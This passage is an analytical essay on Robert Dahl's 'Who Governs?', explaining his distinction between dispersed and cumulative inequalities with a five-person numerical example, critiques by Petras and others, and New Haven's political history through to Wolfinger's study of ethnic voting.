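# Dispersed and Cumulative Inequalities: Notables and Decision Leaders in Dahl's New Haven

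## Dahl's question and his study of New Haven

*Who Governs?* (1961) is a study of political power in New Haven, Connecticut, by Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale University. Dahl asked who actually governs in a democracy when citizens have equal votes but very unequal amounts of other resources they could use to influence government. Nearly every adult in New Haven could vote, but some had far more wealth, knowledge or social standing than others, or easier access to officials.

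Dahl concluded that no single elite governed New Haven in the 1950s. A small group of old families had once held all the main advantages, but these had since spread among different people, and those with much of one advantage often had little of others. Dahl called this a system of dispersed inequalities. His main evidence was that the city's high society and its leading business people, whom he called the Social and Economic Notables, were seldom among those who initiated or vetoed important public decisions.

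The book is central to the community power debate, a long argument among social scientists over who runs cities and how researchers could find out. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the political scientist David Baldwin counts it as the first of the debate's three landmark works and says the debate was less about the concept of power than about democracy.

Dahl drew on earlier accounts of American equality to frame his question. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about the United States of the 1830s, thought its people more equal in fortune and intellect than those of any other country. By the end of the century the British writer James Bryce found a greater number of gigantic fortunes there than anywhere else, yet Americans still treated one another as equals. Belief in equality lasted into Dahl's own day. In a survey he cited of several hundred registered voters in two cities, at least 96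 per cent agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. Dahl wanted to know what this belief meant in practice now that the equality of condition Tocqueville described had gone.

### The elite thesis

Scholars had already offered several answers. Some held that competing parties govern with the voters' consent, others that interest groups govern, and a tradition going back to Machiavelli gave the main role to the resourceful politician. Dahl's main target was a more pessimistic theory, which held that a social and economic elite runs things behind a democratic front. If property, income, status and knowledge are all sources of influence, and a few people have most of them, it seems to follow that those few must hold power.

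Dahl pointed out that in most American cities of the 1950s, the mayors, party chairmen and other visible officials rarely came from wealth and high society. Anyone who believed that a wealthy elite governed therefore had to suppose that it did so covertly, through these officials, by agreements that businessmen reached in their clubs, homes and offices.

Robert and Helen Lynd had used this explanation in two famous books on Muncie, Indiana, *Middletown* (1929) and *Middletown in Transition* (1937). Floyd Hunter, a sociologist who had spent years working for community agencies, took it further in *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of Atlanta, which he called "Regional City". Hunter asked professionals and reputedly powerful people to name the city's most powerful people, a method that critics called reputational. Their answers led him to a small group of corporate leaders. In passages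 that Lukes (2005) quotes at length in *Power*, Hunter wrote that these men controlled spending by public and private health and welfare agencies, and that they used luncheon clubs and other associations to keep down public discussion of anything they had not approved. He wrote that professionals in the middle might comment on policy, usually without effect, and that most of the population had no voice in it.

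C. Wright Mills (1956), also a sociologist, made a related argument about the whole country in *The Power Elite*. He held that the heads of the large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch had come to take part together in nearly all decisions with wide effects. He avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it assumes that an economic class rules politically, which he thought a researcher ought to show, and because it leaves out the military. He described the elite as an often uneasy coalition of people with similar origins and careers, whose interests coincided on certain matters, above all defence.

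Mills and Dahl both began their histories with an early American elite whose members held wealth, office and social position at once. In Mills's account, that unity loosened in the early nineteenth century and then tightened again, especially after the First World War, until the country was "well beyond the era of romantic pluralism". In Dahl's account of New Haven, these advantages became dispersed among different people and remained so. Mills's account concerns war, the national economy and the federal executive, while Dahl's concerns a single city's schools, parties and building projects, so both can be true and no finding about New Haven can refute Mills directly.

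### Dahl's test for a ruling elite

Dahl answered Hunter and Mills three years before the book came out, in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). He observed that many people like to believe that "they" run things, whether "they" are the old families, the bankers or a party boss. He thought the belief attractive partly because its holders can make it almost impossible to disprove. If a city's visible leaders turn out not to form a ruling elite, a believer can reply that a hidden group stands behind them. If that group does not fit either, the believer can propose another behind it, and so on.

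Dahl set three conditions to stop the regress, which Lukes reproduces. First, the supposed elite must be a well-defined group. Second, there must be a fair sample of important political decisions in which the elite's preferences differed from those of any other likely group. Third, the elite must regularly get its way in those cases.

Without the first condition, a researcher could wait to see who won and then call the winners the elite. The second matters because winning proves little when everyone agrees. If bankers and voters both want a new school, building it does not show which of them has power. The third rules out generalising from a single victory. Dahl complained that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to examine a set of specific cases in this way, and he called the omission "remarkable and indeed astounding".

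The complaint was a fair description of their methods, but it did not show that they were wrong. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff distinguishes three ways of identifying the powerful. In the reputational method, researchers ask informed people for names. In the positional method, which Mills used, they record who holds the top posts and where those people come from. In Dahl's decisional method, they trace who got proposals adopted or stopped. According to Domhoff, later studies of Atlanta that used both the reputational and decisional methods supported Hunter's findings, and a 1963 study of Dallas reached the same conclusion with all three methods. Dahl's side replied that Southern cities were unusual and kept citing New Haven, which is much of the reason a medium-sized Connecticut city became so important in the debate.

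Domhoff, a long-standing critic of Dahl, also objects that the 1958 article made a dispute about substance look like one about method. The objection has some merit, because choosing a method also meant choosing what counts as power. Mills had written that holding a commanding position matters more than making decisions, since failing to act may have greater consequences than acting. Dahl's test detects power only where someone has brought a matter to a decision and people disagree about it.

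### The city and the research

New Haven suited the question because its citizens had real legal equality but were very unequal in other ways. Elections were competitive and essentially honest, apart from occasional manipulation of a few absentee votes. According to *Who Governs?*, the fifty largest property owners in 1957, fewer than one in 1,600 of the taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real property in the city. Most of the fifty were corporations, so their share reflects resources that executives and directors controlled more than it reflects personal fortunes. The United Illuminating Company, an electric utility, had the largest assessment at $22 million, followed by the manufacturer Olin Mathieson at $21 million. Yale ranked only tenth, at $3.6 million, because much of its property was exempt from tax.

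Incomes and schooling varied almost as much:

| Measure | City as a whole | Better-off ward | Worse-off ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family income, 1949 | Median about $2,700; one family in forty had $10,000 or more, over one in five had less than $1,000 | Thirtieth: one family in four had $7,000 or more | Fifth: over half had less than $2,000 |
| Adults who had attended college | About one in six | Thirty-first: nearly half | Twenty-seventh: one in thirty |

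Dahl set aside the First Ward, which was poorer on paper than the Fifth, because three-quarters of its residents were Yale students.

The research ran from 1957 to 1959. Dahl and his colleagues held long interviews with nearly fifty people who had been active in the city's decisions. Raymond Wolfinger, then a graduate student, spent a year working in City Hall, where he could watch decisions being made instead of relying on what people remembered afterwards. Three sample surveys added evidence from a wider range of residents.

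The team concentrated on three fields of decision, which Dahl called issue-areas: party nominations for office, urban redevelopment (the clearing and rebuilding of old districts) and public education. Covering more than one field was essential because a study of redevelopment alone might find a small group in charge but could not show whether the same group also chose the candidates and ran the schools.

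Dahl considered five ways in which the policies of different leaders might come to fit together. The first, covert control by the Economic Notables, was the only one he rejected outright. He wrote that none of the prominent people interviewed had hinted at a secret group, and that several years of inquiry had turned up no clue to one. He added that scholars who claimed to have found covert rule in other cities seemed to have uncovered it without much trouble, so a New Haven cabal would have had to be far better hidden than those. This is strong evidence against a group that met and gave orders, but weaker evidence against influence that needs no orders, because the people interviewed had taken part in decisions and might never have noticed a proposal that nobody dared to make.

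Dahl found patterns of leadership that changed over time, rather than covert rule. Before 1953, different leaders mostly kept to their own fields. After a brief period of bargaining among several leaders, Mayor Richard Lee built a coalition around his own office. The two political parties fought each other throughout.

### Leaders, subleaders and two kinds of influence

Dahl's results depend on a few terms, including "political resource," which means anything a person can use to influence the choices of officials or voters, such as money, social standing, public office, votes, jobs to hand out or information. John Day Jackson had an obvious resource because he owned and published both of New Haven's newspapers and so controlled what the city read. A person with a resource does not necessarily have influence, since they may leave it unused or use it badly.

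A decision leader (Dahl's term is "leader") is someone who successfully initiates or vetoes an important proposal in an issue-area. Mayor Lee was one in redevelopment, the programme on which he built his coalition. A subleader helps decision leaders but has less influence on the outcome, like a ward official who gathers support for the party's candidate. Dahl said there is no sharp line between the strongest subleaders and leaders.

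Initiating or vetoing a proposal is direct influence. A mayor exercises it by proposing to clear a run-down district and getting the plan adopted, and an official exercises it by getting such a plan dropped. Indirect influence works through what leaders expect. Dahl's example was the city elections of 1945 and 1955, which leaders took as a sign that voters favoured certain policies or would at least tolerate them. Without drafting any proposals, the voters affected which ones leaders thought it safe to make.

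Direct and indirect influence are distributed very differently. Dahl drew a diagram of each as an illustration, not a measurement. In the first, a tiny group has great direct influence, while most citizens have very little and many have none. In the second, most citizens have moderate indirect influence, because elected leaders constantly keep constituents' real or imagined preferences in mind. Depending on which diagram a reader looks at, the city can seem to be ruled by a few or to have something close to popular government.

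Most of the argument since has concerned direct influence. Baldwin notes that success in initiating and vetoing was only one of six working measures of influence in the book, and that critics largely ignored the other five. Dahl nonetheless relied on that one measure when he counted how many notables were among those who won. The count does not quite match his own 1958 test, which was whether an elite's preferences prevail, because a group could in principle get what it wanted while other people did the proposing.

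### Why cumulation came first

In *Who Governs?*, Dahl broke his large question into smaller ones. The first was whether inequalities in resources were cumulative, so that people better off in one resource were usually better off in the others too. The other questions covered how the city made its decisions, whether the same people made all of them, whether leaders formed a united group, how much the vote counted, and whether any of this was changing.

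In the elite thesis, rule by one group follows from great inequality in wealth, status and knowledge. That inference holds only if the same people have the most of all three. If one group in a city owns most of the property and another has the loyalty of most of the voters, both resources are very unequally held, yet neither group can govern without dealing with the other. If a single group has both, it no longer needs to bargain.

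Whether inequalities are cumulative also affects how far leaders can shape what citizens want, though Dahl admitted that he could not settle the extent of this influence by direct evidence. Leaders respond to voters' preferences but also help to form them, so a policy that follows public opinion may only reflect views that the leaders themselves created. Dahl reasoned that this power would be greatest where all the leaders came from one stratum and shared the same aims, as the old families of New Haven once did. Such leaders could pool their resources, and ordinary citizens would hear of few alternatives. Where leaders differ and compete for support, they counter one another's persuasion, and citizens have other sources of information.

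## What cumulative and dispersed inequalities are

Dahl defined both terms in a two-page chapter of *Who Governs?* that closes his history of the city's officeholders. Inequalities are cumulative when a person who is much better off than another in one political resource, such as wealth, is usually better off in almost every other. His example was the patrician elite that ran New Haven before 1840. Inequalities are dispersed, or noncumulative, when each resource is still distributed unequally but people with a lot of one do not usually have a lot of the others.

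Cumulative and dispersed inequalities differ in the extent to which people who have more of one resource also have more of others. Wealth can be just as unequal in a dispersed city as in a cumulative one, so knowing how unequal New Haven's incomes were is not enough to tell which kind of city it was.

Dahl used "dispersed" in two senses, which can be confusing. He wrote that political resources in the agrarian America of the early republic were dispersed almost equally. He also wrote that industry dispersed the resources of New Haven's old oligarchy, although it made none of them equal. Farmers in the agrarian republic had similar amounts of most resources, whereas people in industrial New Haven had very different amounts of each, and those with the most of one resource often did not have the most of another.

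Dahl held that industry had concentrated resources in the country as a whole but dispersed them in New Haven. In *Aseptic Neutrality*, a hostile study of Dahl's book, the political scientist James Petras (1970) pointed out that if Dahl was right, the city had moved in the opposite direction to the country, so its history could not represent the nation's. This is a fair warning against generalising, but it does not make Dahl's account inconsistent, since a country that began with rough equality and a city that began with an oligarchy could both end up with dispersed inequalities.

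Both terms describe what people have, not how they use it, so a group favored by cumulative inequality has the means to rule but may not do so. In *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) called confusing potential with actual power perhaps the most common basic error in studies of this kind.

### Dahl's six properties

Later in the book, where he turned to how citizens use their resources, Dahl spelled out what he meant by a system of dispersed inequalities. He gave it six properties:

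1. Different citizens have many different kinds of resources for influencing officials.
2. With few exceptions, citizens hold these resources unequally.
3. The people who are best off in one kind of resource are often badly off in many others.
4. No one resource dominates all the others in all key decisions, or even in most of them.
5. With some exceptions, a resource is effective in some issue-areas or some particular decisions but not in all.
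6. Virtually nobody, and certainly no group of more than a few people, has no resources at all.

Only one of the six statements, that people rich in one resource are often badly off in others, is about how resources combine. A city with cumulative inequalities could also have many kinds of resources, all unequally distributed, and every labourer there could still have a vote and some free time. Two other statements, that no resource dominates and that each works only in some fields, are about how effective resources are. Dahl needed them because having more of a resource than others do helps a person little if that resource has no effect on officials.

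Later writers have sometimes conflated these ideas. The political scientist John Manley, in *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), explained "noncumulative" as meaning that most people have some power resources and that no single asset, such as money, confers excessive power. Dahl's original definition was about whether the same people lead in everything, which Manley's explanation leaves out. A city would fit Manley's description even if one family ranked first in ten resources, none of them decisive alone, and everyone else had a little of each. Yet that city's inequalities would be as cumulative as possible.

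The claim that everyone has some resource is the weakest of the six. Petras called it meaningless because citizens can help or hinder official policy even under a totalitarian government, and he thought the important question was how unequal their power is. He was right about the claim taken alone, because it rules out a class of people with no means of influence but doesn't show whether those means are enough to win anything.

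### A city of five people

Suppose, for example, that five people rank from 5 (the most) to 1 (the least) in wealth, social standing and votes. "Votes" here means a following among the voters, since each person casts only one ballot. Petras complained that Dahl neglected the difference between money or status, which an individual can have, and numbers, which only a group can have. A thousand poor voters have a large resource if they act together, but each has very little alone.

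In the table, each set of three figures gives a person's rank in wealth, standing and votes, in that order.

| Person | Cumulative city | Total | Dispersed city | Total | Dispersed city, wealth counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5, 1, 3 | 9 | 54 |
| Burke | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 45 |
| Cole | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3, 5, 1 | 9 | 36 |
| Dunn | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 5 | 9 | 27 |
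| Ellis | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 4, 4 | 9 | 18 |

Each resource is distributed with the same inequality in both cities, with one person at each rank from 5 (highest) to 1. In the cumulative city, Adams has the most of every resource and Ellis the least, so their totals are 15 and 3. In the dispersed city, all five people have a total of 9.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For five people, it equals 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences between each person's two ranks. In the cumulative city every difference is zero, so every correlation is 1. For wealth and standing in the dispersed city, the differences are 4, 1, −2, 0 and −3. Their squares add up to 30, which gives a correlation of −0.5. The other two pairs of resources also give −0.5.

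People can rank in exactly opposite orders on two resources, but their order on a third cannot then be the opposite of both. With *k* resources, the lowest possible average correlation between pairs is −1/(*k* − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten resources. Dahl believed that there were many kinds of political resource, so in a city with dispersed inequalities in his sense, most correlations would be close to zero, and the rich would not regularly be obscure and unpopular.

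The equal totals are also specific to this extreme case. Dispersion narrows the gaps in people's overall resources but does not always close them. If *r* is the average correlation between the three resources, the variance of the five totals (a measure of how spread out they are) is 6 + 12*r*. This is 18 in the cumulative city, 0 in the dispersed one, and 6 in a city where the resources are unrelated. In that last city, some people would by chance have a lot of two or three resources, and others little of any.

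### When one resource outweighs the rest

Adding up the ranks treats first place in standing as equal to first place in wealth, which may be wrong. This was Petras's main objection to the idea of dispersed inequalities. He observed that control of the media and a single vote are both political resources, but that it is hard to see how they are equal. He also thought it misleading to count money as one resource among many, because it pays for election campaigns, opens business opportunities to politicians and provides the investment a city needs to grow.

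The last column of the table shows the totals if wealth counts ten times as much as each of the other two resources. They are 54, 45, 36, 27 and 18, in exact order of wealth, and Adams has three times as much as Ellis. Wealth now dominates the city, even though nobody's rank in any resource has changed and every correlation is still −0.5, which is as dispersed as three resources can be.

This is why Dahl needed the separate condition that no resource dominates. Evidence that rich people are seldom popular, or that popular people are seldom rich, cannot establish it. That takes a test like Dahl's of 1958, applied to decisions in which the two resources were on opposite sides. The weight of ten is only an illustration, and Petras offered no figure, so the example shows that dispersion is not enough but does not show that money outweighed votes in New Haven.

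In the cumulative city, Adams has the most of every resource, so people who disagree about whether money matters more than votes can still agree that he is the most powerful. In the dispersed city, who is most powerful depends on how much weight each resource gets, which helps explain why scholars could accept Dahl's account of who held what and still dispute his conclusion.

Dahl's condition that each resource works only in some fields also affects who leads in the example. Suppose that one resource counts ten times as much as the others in each field: wealth in redevelopment, votes in party nominations, and standing in the schools. Adams then leads in redevelopment, Dunn in nominations and Cole in the schools, each with 54. In the cumulative city, Adams would lead in all three fields.

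### Between the two extremes

Dahl defined his terms with words such as "usually" and "often", and he set no threshold at which inequality stops being cumulative. Any real city lies somewhere between the two patterns in the table, and its position can depend on whether one looks at the whole population or only at the top.

If wealth and standing in a large city each followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the richer of two randomly chosen residents would have the higher standing two times in three. That comes close to Dahl's description of cumulative inequality. Yet only about one in eight of the richest 1% would also be in the 1% with the highest standing. A historian comparing lists of the richest and the most eminent families would find mostly different names and might well call the inequalities dispersed.

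Both descriptions of this city would be accurate. The elite thesis is about the people at the very top, so the lists matter more for judging it than the correlation across the whole population. An overlap of one in eight means that the two groups consist mostly of different people, but it is also about thirteen times what chance would produce if their resources were unrelated.

### Related ideas

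The sociologist Gerhard Lenski took up a similar problem seven years before Dahl's book. In *Status Crystallization*, Lenski (1954) objected that most thinkers from Aristotle to Marx and after had described society as a single hierarchy in which each person has one position. He proposed also measuring how consistent a person's positions are across several hierarchies. Using a Detroit survey, he ranked people by income, occupation, education and ethnic background. For each person, he squared the differences between the four scores and their average, added the squares, and subtracted the square root of the sum from 100. He described people with a high result as having high status crystallization.

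Everyone in the cumulative city, from Adams to Ellis, has perfect crystallization. In the dispersed city the square root is about 2.8 for Adams and Cole, 2.4 for Dunn and Ellis, and 1.4 for Burke, who is near the middle in everything. Lenski's score describes individual people, whereas Dahl was describing a city. In *Social Stratification*, the sociologist David Grusky applies the term "crystallization" to whole societies and measures it by the correlations among the assets that people hold. The five-person example compares the two cities in the same way.

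According to the reference entry *status crystallization*, Lenski argued that inconsistent positions make a person's status ambiguous and so create social tension. In his Detroit survey, people with inconsistent positions were more likely to vote Democratic and to favour liberal policies. Dahl was more interested in how the separation of resources prevented any one group from governing alone. Both could be right about the same person. A rich man whom the old families look down on for his origins may resent it, and he also has the money to oppose them.

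Economists now describe the step from dispersed to cumulative inequality as a correlation-increasing transfer. Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon analysed this change in *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status* (1982). It takes two people, each ahead of the other in something, and rearranges their holdings so that one has the larger amount of everything and the other has the smaller. In the dispersed city, Adams has (5, 1, 3) and Ellis has (1, 4, 4). If they swap their standing and votes, Adams has (5, 4, 4) and Ellis has (1, 1, 3).

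Six such transfers are enough to turn the dispersed city into the cumulative one. After each transfer, each of the three resources (wealth, standing and votes) still has one person at every rank. Someone who measured inequality in each resource separately would therefore see no change, even though one person ends up leading in all three.

Atkinson and Bourguignon showed that the effect of such a transfer on total welfare depends on how having one good affects the value of the other. If a second good is worth less to people who already have plenty of the first, concentrating both among the same people lowers total welfare. Concentration can raise it if each good makes the other more valuable.

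A newspaper owner with a large personal following may get more influence from each resource than two people who have one apiece. Multiplying the ranks instead of adding them is a simple way to represent this. The five people in the cumulative city then score 125, 64, 27, 8 and 1, and Adams alone has more than half of the total. In the dispersed city they score 15, 24, 15, 20 and 16, and Burke has the highest score without ranking first in any resource. If resources reinforce one another, adding the ranks understates how much it matters whether the same people hold them.

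In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished monopoly from dominance. A person or group has a monopoly of a good when they hold it against all rivals. A good is dominant when those who have it can use it to command a wide range of other goods. Walzer thought that egalitarians had concentrated too much on breaking up monopolies and should try to reduce dominance. He was willing to let some people have far more money than others, and other people far more political office, provided that neither advantage brought other advantages with it. He called this ideal complex equality. It closely resembles dispersed inequalities, which Dahl presented as a description rather than an ideal.

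Dahl and Walzer also meant different things by dominance. For Dahl, a resource dominates if it outweighs the others when officials make decisions. For Walzer, a good dominates through conversion, meaning that its holders use it to obtain other goods. When wealth counts ten times as much in the five-person city, Adams dominates in Dahl's sense, though he still has the lowest standing. If wealth were dominant in Walzer's sense, he would use it to acquire standing and votes, and the city's inequalities would become cumulative. The rich can therefore rule even where resources are dispersed, either because wealth already outweighs the other resources or because they can use it to acquire them.

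### Neither equality nor popular rule

Even when inequalities are dispersed, the people who lead in different resources may want the same things. In the example, Adams, Cole and Dunn between them rank first in wealth, standing and votes. If they agree, Burke and Ellis face a united group much as they would in the cumulative city. Dahl treated the unity of leaders as a separate question, and he judged New Haven's large employers too disparate to act together, although the eight biggest employed about a third of the labour force. Petras replied that employers everywhere share an interest in low labour costs and favourable government policy. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that people who hold different resources have different aims, but it does not prove that the employers acted on their shared interest.

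Dahl wrote in *Who Governs?* that even after the end of oligarchy, New Haven's system was a long way from the political equality that democratic philosophers had advocated and nearly every American professed to support. Although an elite no longer ruled, the people did not rule in the strict sense either. Wrong, who read the book at the time, took the same point from it.

In another essay of the period, quoted in Richard Krouse's *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982), Dahl asked whether anyone with democratic beliefs could be content with the American system merely because it was not an oligarchy. He compared the system to Aristotle's *politeia*, a mixed constitution that combines features of oligarchy and democracy and is only a second-best form of government.

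Krouse argues that Dahl's early theory nonetheless left little room for anything better than the existing competition among minorities. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl worried that much wider participation might weaken support for democratic rules, since surveys suggested that poorer and less active citizens held more authoritarian views. On Krouse's reading, this left dictatorship as the only practical alternative. That conclusion depends on Dahl's view of ordinary citizens, and his definition of dispersed inequality doesn't require it. A city could distribute each resource more equally while different people still had the most of each.

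## From patricians to entrepreneurs to ex-plebes, 1784 to the 1950s

To explain how New Haven's inequalities became dispersed, Dahl traced its public offices through three successive groups, which he called the patricians, the entrepreneurs and the ex-plebes. He relied heavily on a chart of the parties and occupations of the city's mayors from 1784, when New Haven became a city, to 1953. In his account, each new group took the offices but not everything else its predecessors had, so different groups came, step by step, to hold different resources.

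| Resource | Before 1842 | 1842 to 1900 | From 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social standing and education | Patricians | Patricians | Old families |
| Wealth and business positions | Patricians | Entrepreneurs | Business leaders |
| Popularity with voters | Patricians | Entrepreneurs | Ex-plebes |
| Public office and city jobs | Patricians | Entrepreneurs | Ex-plebes |

### The patricians

The patricians were a small circle of established families, and many of their mayors were lawyers. They belonged to Connecticut's "Standing Order", an alliance of Congregational ministers, Federalist politicians and leading families. The Congregational church was the state's official church until 1818, so control of religion was a political resource, like wealth, schooling and office.

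Dahl reported that the city had about 600 adult men in 1784. Of these, 343 qualified to vote and 249 voted, roughly two in five of all adult men. The limits on voting helped the patricians but cannot fully explain their hold on office, since more than half of the men could have voted against them.

Public voting gave them a further advantage. Under the Stand-Up Law of 1801, men had to vote in the open, where a landlord, creditor or minister could see how they voted. A tenant who opposed his landlord's candidate might fear for his lease, so property could also bring a landlord votes. New Haven had the secret ballot from 1826. A landlord could then no longer check how his tenant had voted, and the same wealth gave him less influence over elections.

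Religious dissent and party competition also weakened the patricians. Episcopalians, Baptists and Methodists had reason to resent the state church and the party that defended it. Once the Jeffersonian Republicans were competing with the Federalists, ambitious politicians could gain by seeking support from people the Standing Order had ignored.

Petras doubted that this elite had ever been as dominant as Dahl believed. He pointed out that six Democratic-Republican or Democratic mayors and six Federalists won election between 1793 and 1839. Only 26 per cent of the population belonged to the Congregational church in 1787. Roger Sherman, the first mayor, was a farmer's son who had worked as a shoemaker. Petras also complained that Dahl had not listed the mayors' wealth, so readers could not check whether the richest men held the office.

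The missing figures on wealth are a gap. The other points are weaker objections, because inequalities can be cumulative even when members of the elite belong to rival parties or have risen from below. Sherman had signed the Declaration of Independence before he became mayor, so he already had standing by then. A church that included a quarter of the people but had legal privileges over the rest is closer to evidence for an oligarchy than against one.

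Petras was also inconsistent about the period. He wrote that a ruling-class oligarchy used the early town-meeting government as its instrument, but he later described early New Haven as a pluralistic society whose citizens had relatively equal resources.

### The entrepreneurs

The patricians lost the mayor's office in 1842 to Philip Galpin, the first of a series of businessmen. Chauncey Jerome, who became mayor in 1854, had become known for mass-producing cheap brass clocks. James English, who made his money in lumber and clocks, rose through local and state offices to become a congressman and then governor of Connecticut, though he was never mayor. Jerome and English had both started in carpentry.

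In Dahl's account, industry separated wealth from social standing because a man could get rich in manufacturing without the old families' approval. He still could not acquire their ancestry or, in middle age, a Yale education, and the old families decided whom to invite into their homes. According to *Who Governs?*, the entrepreneurs split a unified elite by taking the leading positions in business and public life, while the patricians kept their social standing and education.

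It is less obvious why political office went to the newly wealthy instead of staying with the old families. Many patricians moved into banking and the professions instead. Party competition probably mattered too. Once politicians had to win over a large electorate that voted by secret ballot, a manufacturer who had once worked with his hands may have been easier to elect than a lawyer from a famous family.

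The city's inequalities were now only partly dispersed. They fell into two groups, with social standing and education in one and wealth, popularity and office in the other. A manufacturer could lack standing and education and still have most of what he needed to run the city.

Dahl and Petras largely agree about these years. Petras thought local businessmen wanted office because city government could help their firms expand and deal with trade unions. He also cited the period as evidence against Dahl's later argument, because business leaders held office themselves while industrial capitalism took shape.

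### The ex-plebes

Immigration brought the next split, between popularity and wealth. According to figures from Dahl quoted in *Poles at the Polls* (Trojanowski, 1988), immigrants were rare in New Haven in 1820, but by 1910 a third of the population was foreign-born and another third had at least one immigrant parent. Most immigrants had little money or standing, but the men could become citizens and vote.

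Ward elections made immigrants' votes useful sooner than citywide elections could. An immigrant group with a majority in one neighbourhood could elect an alderman even if most voters elsewhere in the city would have rejected him. Dahl could therefore look for the ex-plebes among the aldermen of 1900 as well as among the mayors. Cornelius Driscoll, an Irish-born lawyer, was elected mayor in 1899.

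Shertzer, who used census records to measure the size of ethnic enclaves in the wards of five major American cities in 1900 and 1910, describes how immigrants could turn their numbers into political power. They had to become citizens, register to vote and form voting blocs that politicians took seriously before they could compete for a share of the jobs and contracts that came with building sewers and transport.

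New Haven's politicians had strong reasons to help immigrants. A party that found an immigrant a job or put one of his countrymen on the ballot could expect his vote and perhaps his relatives' votes. Dahl called the result "a politics of assimilation rather than a politics of reform". Immigrants used politics to get into American society as it was, and their leaders seldom asked them to change how property was distributed.

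The Democrats were strongest among the Irish. Isaac and Louis Ullman, Jewish brothers and businessmen who led the Republicans early in the twentieth century, courted the Italians. Neither was ever mayor, so a chart of mayors omits two of the most important politicians of the period. They also combined business success with political leadership at a time when, in Dahl's scheme, the two were separating.

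Irish families were 13 per cent of those in a 1933 survey that Dahl used, but the Irish held almost half of the city government's jobs. Their over-representation ratio, which is a group's share of positions divided by its share of the population, was a little under four. Everyone else made up 87 per cent of families and held just over half of the jobs, a ratio of about 0.6. The Irish had won office through their popularity and gained jobs through office, but other immigrants were still far behind.

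That imbalance gave the Republicans an opening. Luconi's *From William C. Celentano to Barack Obama* (2009) recounts that they nominated William Celentano, an Italian-American undertaker, to draw Italian voters away from the Irish-dominated Democrats. He lost in 1939. During the Second World War the party passed him over because Italy was an enemy country, but he won in 1945 and served four two-year terms.

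By then, in Dahl's account, a man no longer needed to come from a rich or old family to win the most votes. Petras complained, unfairly, that Dahl never explained how popularity had become separate from wealth. Immigration, ward elections and party competition together provide an explanation. Petras made a stronger point when he noted that popular politicians may still serve the rich, since we can't tell from a politician's origins whose interests he serves.

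Petras also thought Dahl exaggerated how far down the social scale officeholders came from. Only one ex-plebe mayor, John W. Murphy, a business agent for the cigar workers' union, came from organised labour. Law was the most common occupation among mayors in both the patrician and the ex-plebe periods. Petras concluded that office had passed from professionals to manufacturers to white-collar workers, all within the middle class, and that nothing in this sequence showed workers or the poor gaining influence.

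He was largely right about who became mayor. But Dahl claimed that different people now led in different resources, and a lawyer from an immigrant family could be far more popular but far less rich than a factory owner. The point counts more against anyone who reads the history as a steady advance towards equality.

### Three stages of assimilation

Dahl generalised from this history to a theory of how immigrant groups enter politics. He thought that ethnic politics was a passing phase, and that each group went through it in three stages:

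1. Almost everyone in the group is working class. Its members have similar interests and vote alike, but they depend on politicians from groups that arrived earlier. Their own candidates get only minor offices, mostly in the wards where the group lives.
2. A significant number have white-collar jobs, and the group's vote begins to divide. It now has leaders who can run for citywide office. They can still win heavily among their own people, especially if they avoid economic questions on which those people disagree.
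3. The group is spread across the social classes, with large numbers in the middle and upper ones. Its prosperous members find friends and marriage partners outside it, and they often find ethnic appeals "embarrassing or meaningless".

Celentano was Dahl's main example of a second-stage politician. Time's *The New Melting Pot* reports that Dahl dated the end of the process to roughly 1920 for the Germans, 1930 for the Irish, 1940 for the Russians and 1950 for the Italians. Black residents had not reached that point, though Dahl expected them to follow much the same path. The American Prospect's *Model City* calls this expectation the most striking limit of his pluralism.

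The theory matters to dispersed inequality because ethnic loyalty gave the ex-plebes a resource of their own. A poor man's son could win votes from people who saw his success as their own. If that loyalty faded, politicians would need another way to be popular, which money might buy more easily.

Dahl thought the ethnic politicians were being replaced by the "new men" of the 1950s, above all Richard Lee, who beat Celentano in 1953. Ethnic politicians had mainly offered benefits, such as jobs and nominations, that one person or group could have only if another went without. Lee campaigned on rebuilding the city. Dahl wrote that such policies "emphasized shared benefits to citizens in general rather than to specific categories". They could attract middle-class voters who had no use for a city job, and they required technical skills that the older politicians lacked. Shelterforce's *The Rebirth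 of Urbanism* (2005) quotes Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist who later wrote a history of the city, calling Lee's staff the "smartest and most arrogant people" ever to manage so modest a place.

The benefits may not really have been shared. Petras pointed to Dahl's own brief remarks that redevelopment had directly hurt several hundred slum dwellers and a handful of small businessmen. Corporations, meanwhile, received prepared land in good locations and a profit on their old property. A new city centre may benefit everyone who shops there, but people who lose their homes to make room for it suffer a loss that other residents do not.

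Dahl also connected the new politics to a broad agreement on basic beliefs. Stone and Whelan (2009), in *Through A Glass Darkly*, argue that the racial conflicts of the 1960s soon showed how little agreement there was. Their objection concerns the future Dahl expected more than the past he described. Lee did win elections on a programme of redevelopment, however it turned out later.

### Did ethnic voting fade?

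The best-known challenge to the three stages came from Wolfinger, Dahl's own observer in City Hall, who thought the theory plausible but found that the city's Italians did not fit it. They were still voting as a bloc in the late 1950s and early 1960s, well into the generation born in the United States, by which time Dahl thought their ethnic politics had ended.

In *The Development and Persistence of Ethnic Voting*, Wolfinger (1965) distinguished two kinds of ethnic voting. Members of a group may favour one party more than their incomes, occupations and other characteristics would predict. They may also cross party lines to support or oppose a candidate because of his origins. An Irish factory worker who votes Democratic may have the same reasons as other factory workers, but an Italian Democrat who switches to the Republicans for Celentano is probably doing so because Celentano is Italian.

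In Dahl's theory, a growing middle class divides an ethnic group's interests and so weakens its vote. Wolfinger explained the Italians' behaviour by arguing that a group needs a middle class before it can produce a serious candidate for a major office, because parties rarely nominate labourers for mayor. Ethnic voting should therefore be strongest in the second and third generations, when the group has its own candidates for major offices.
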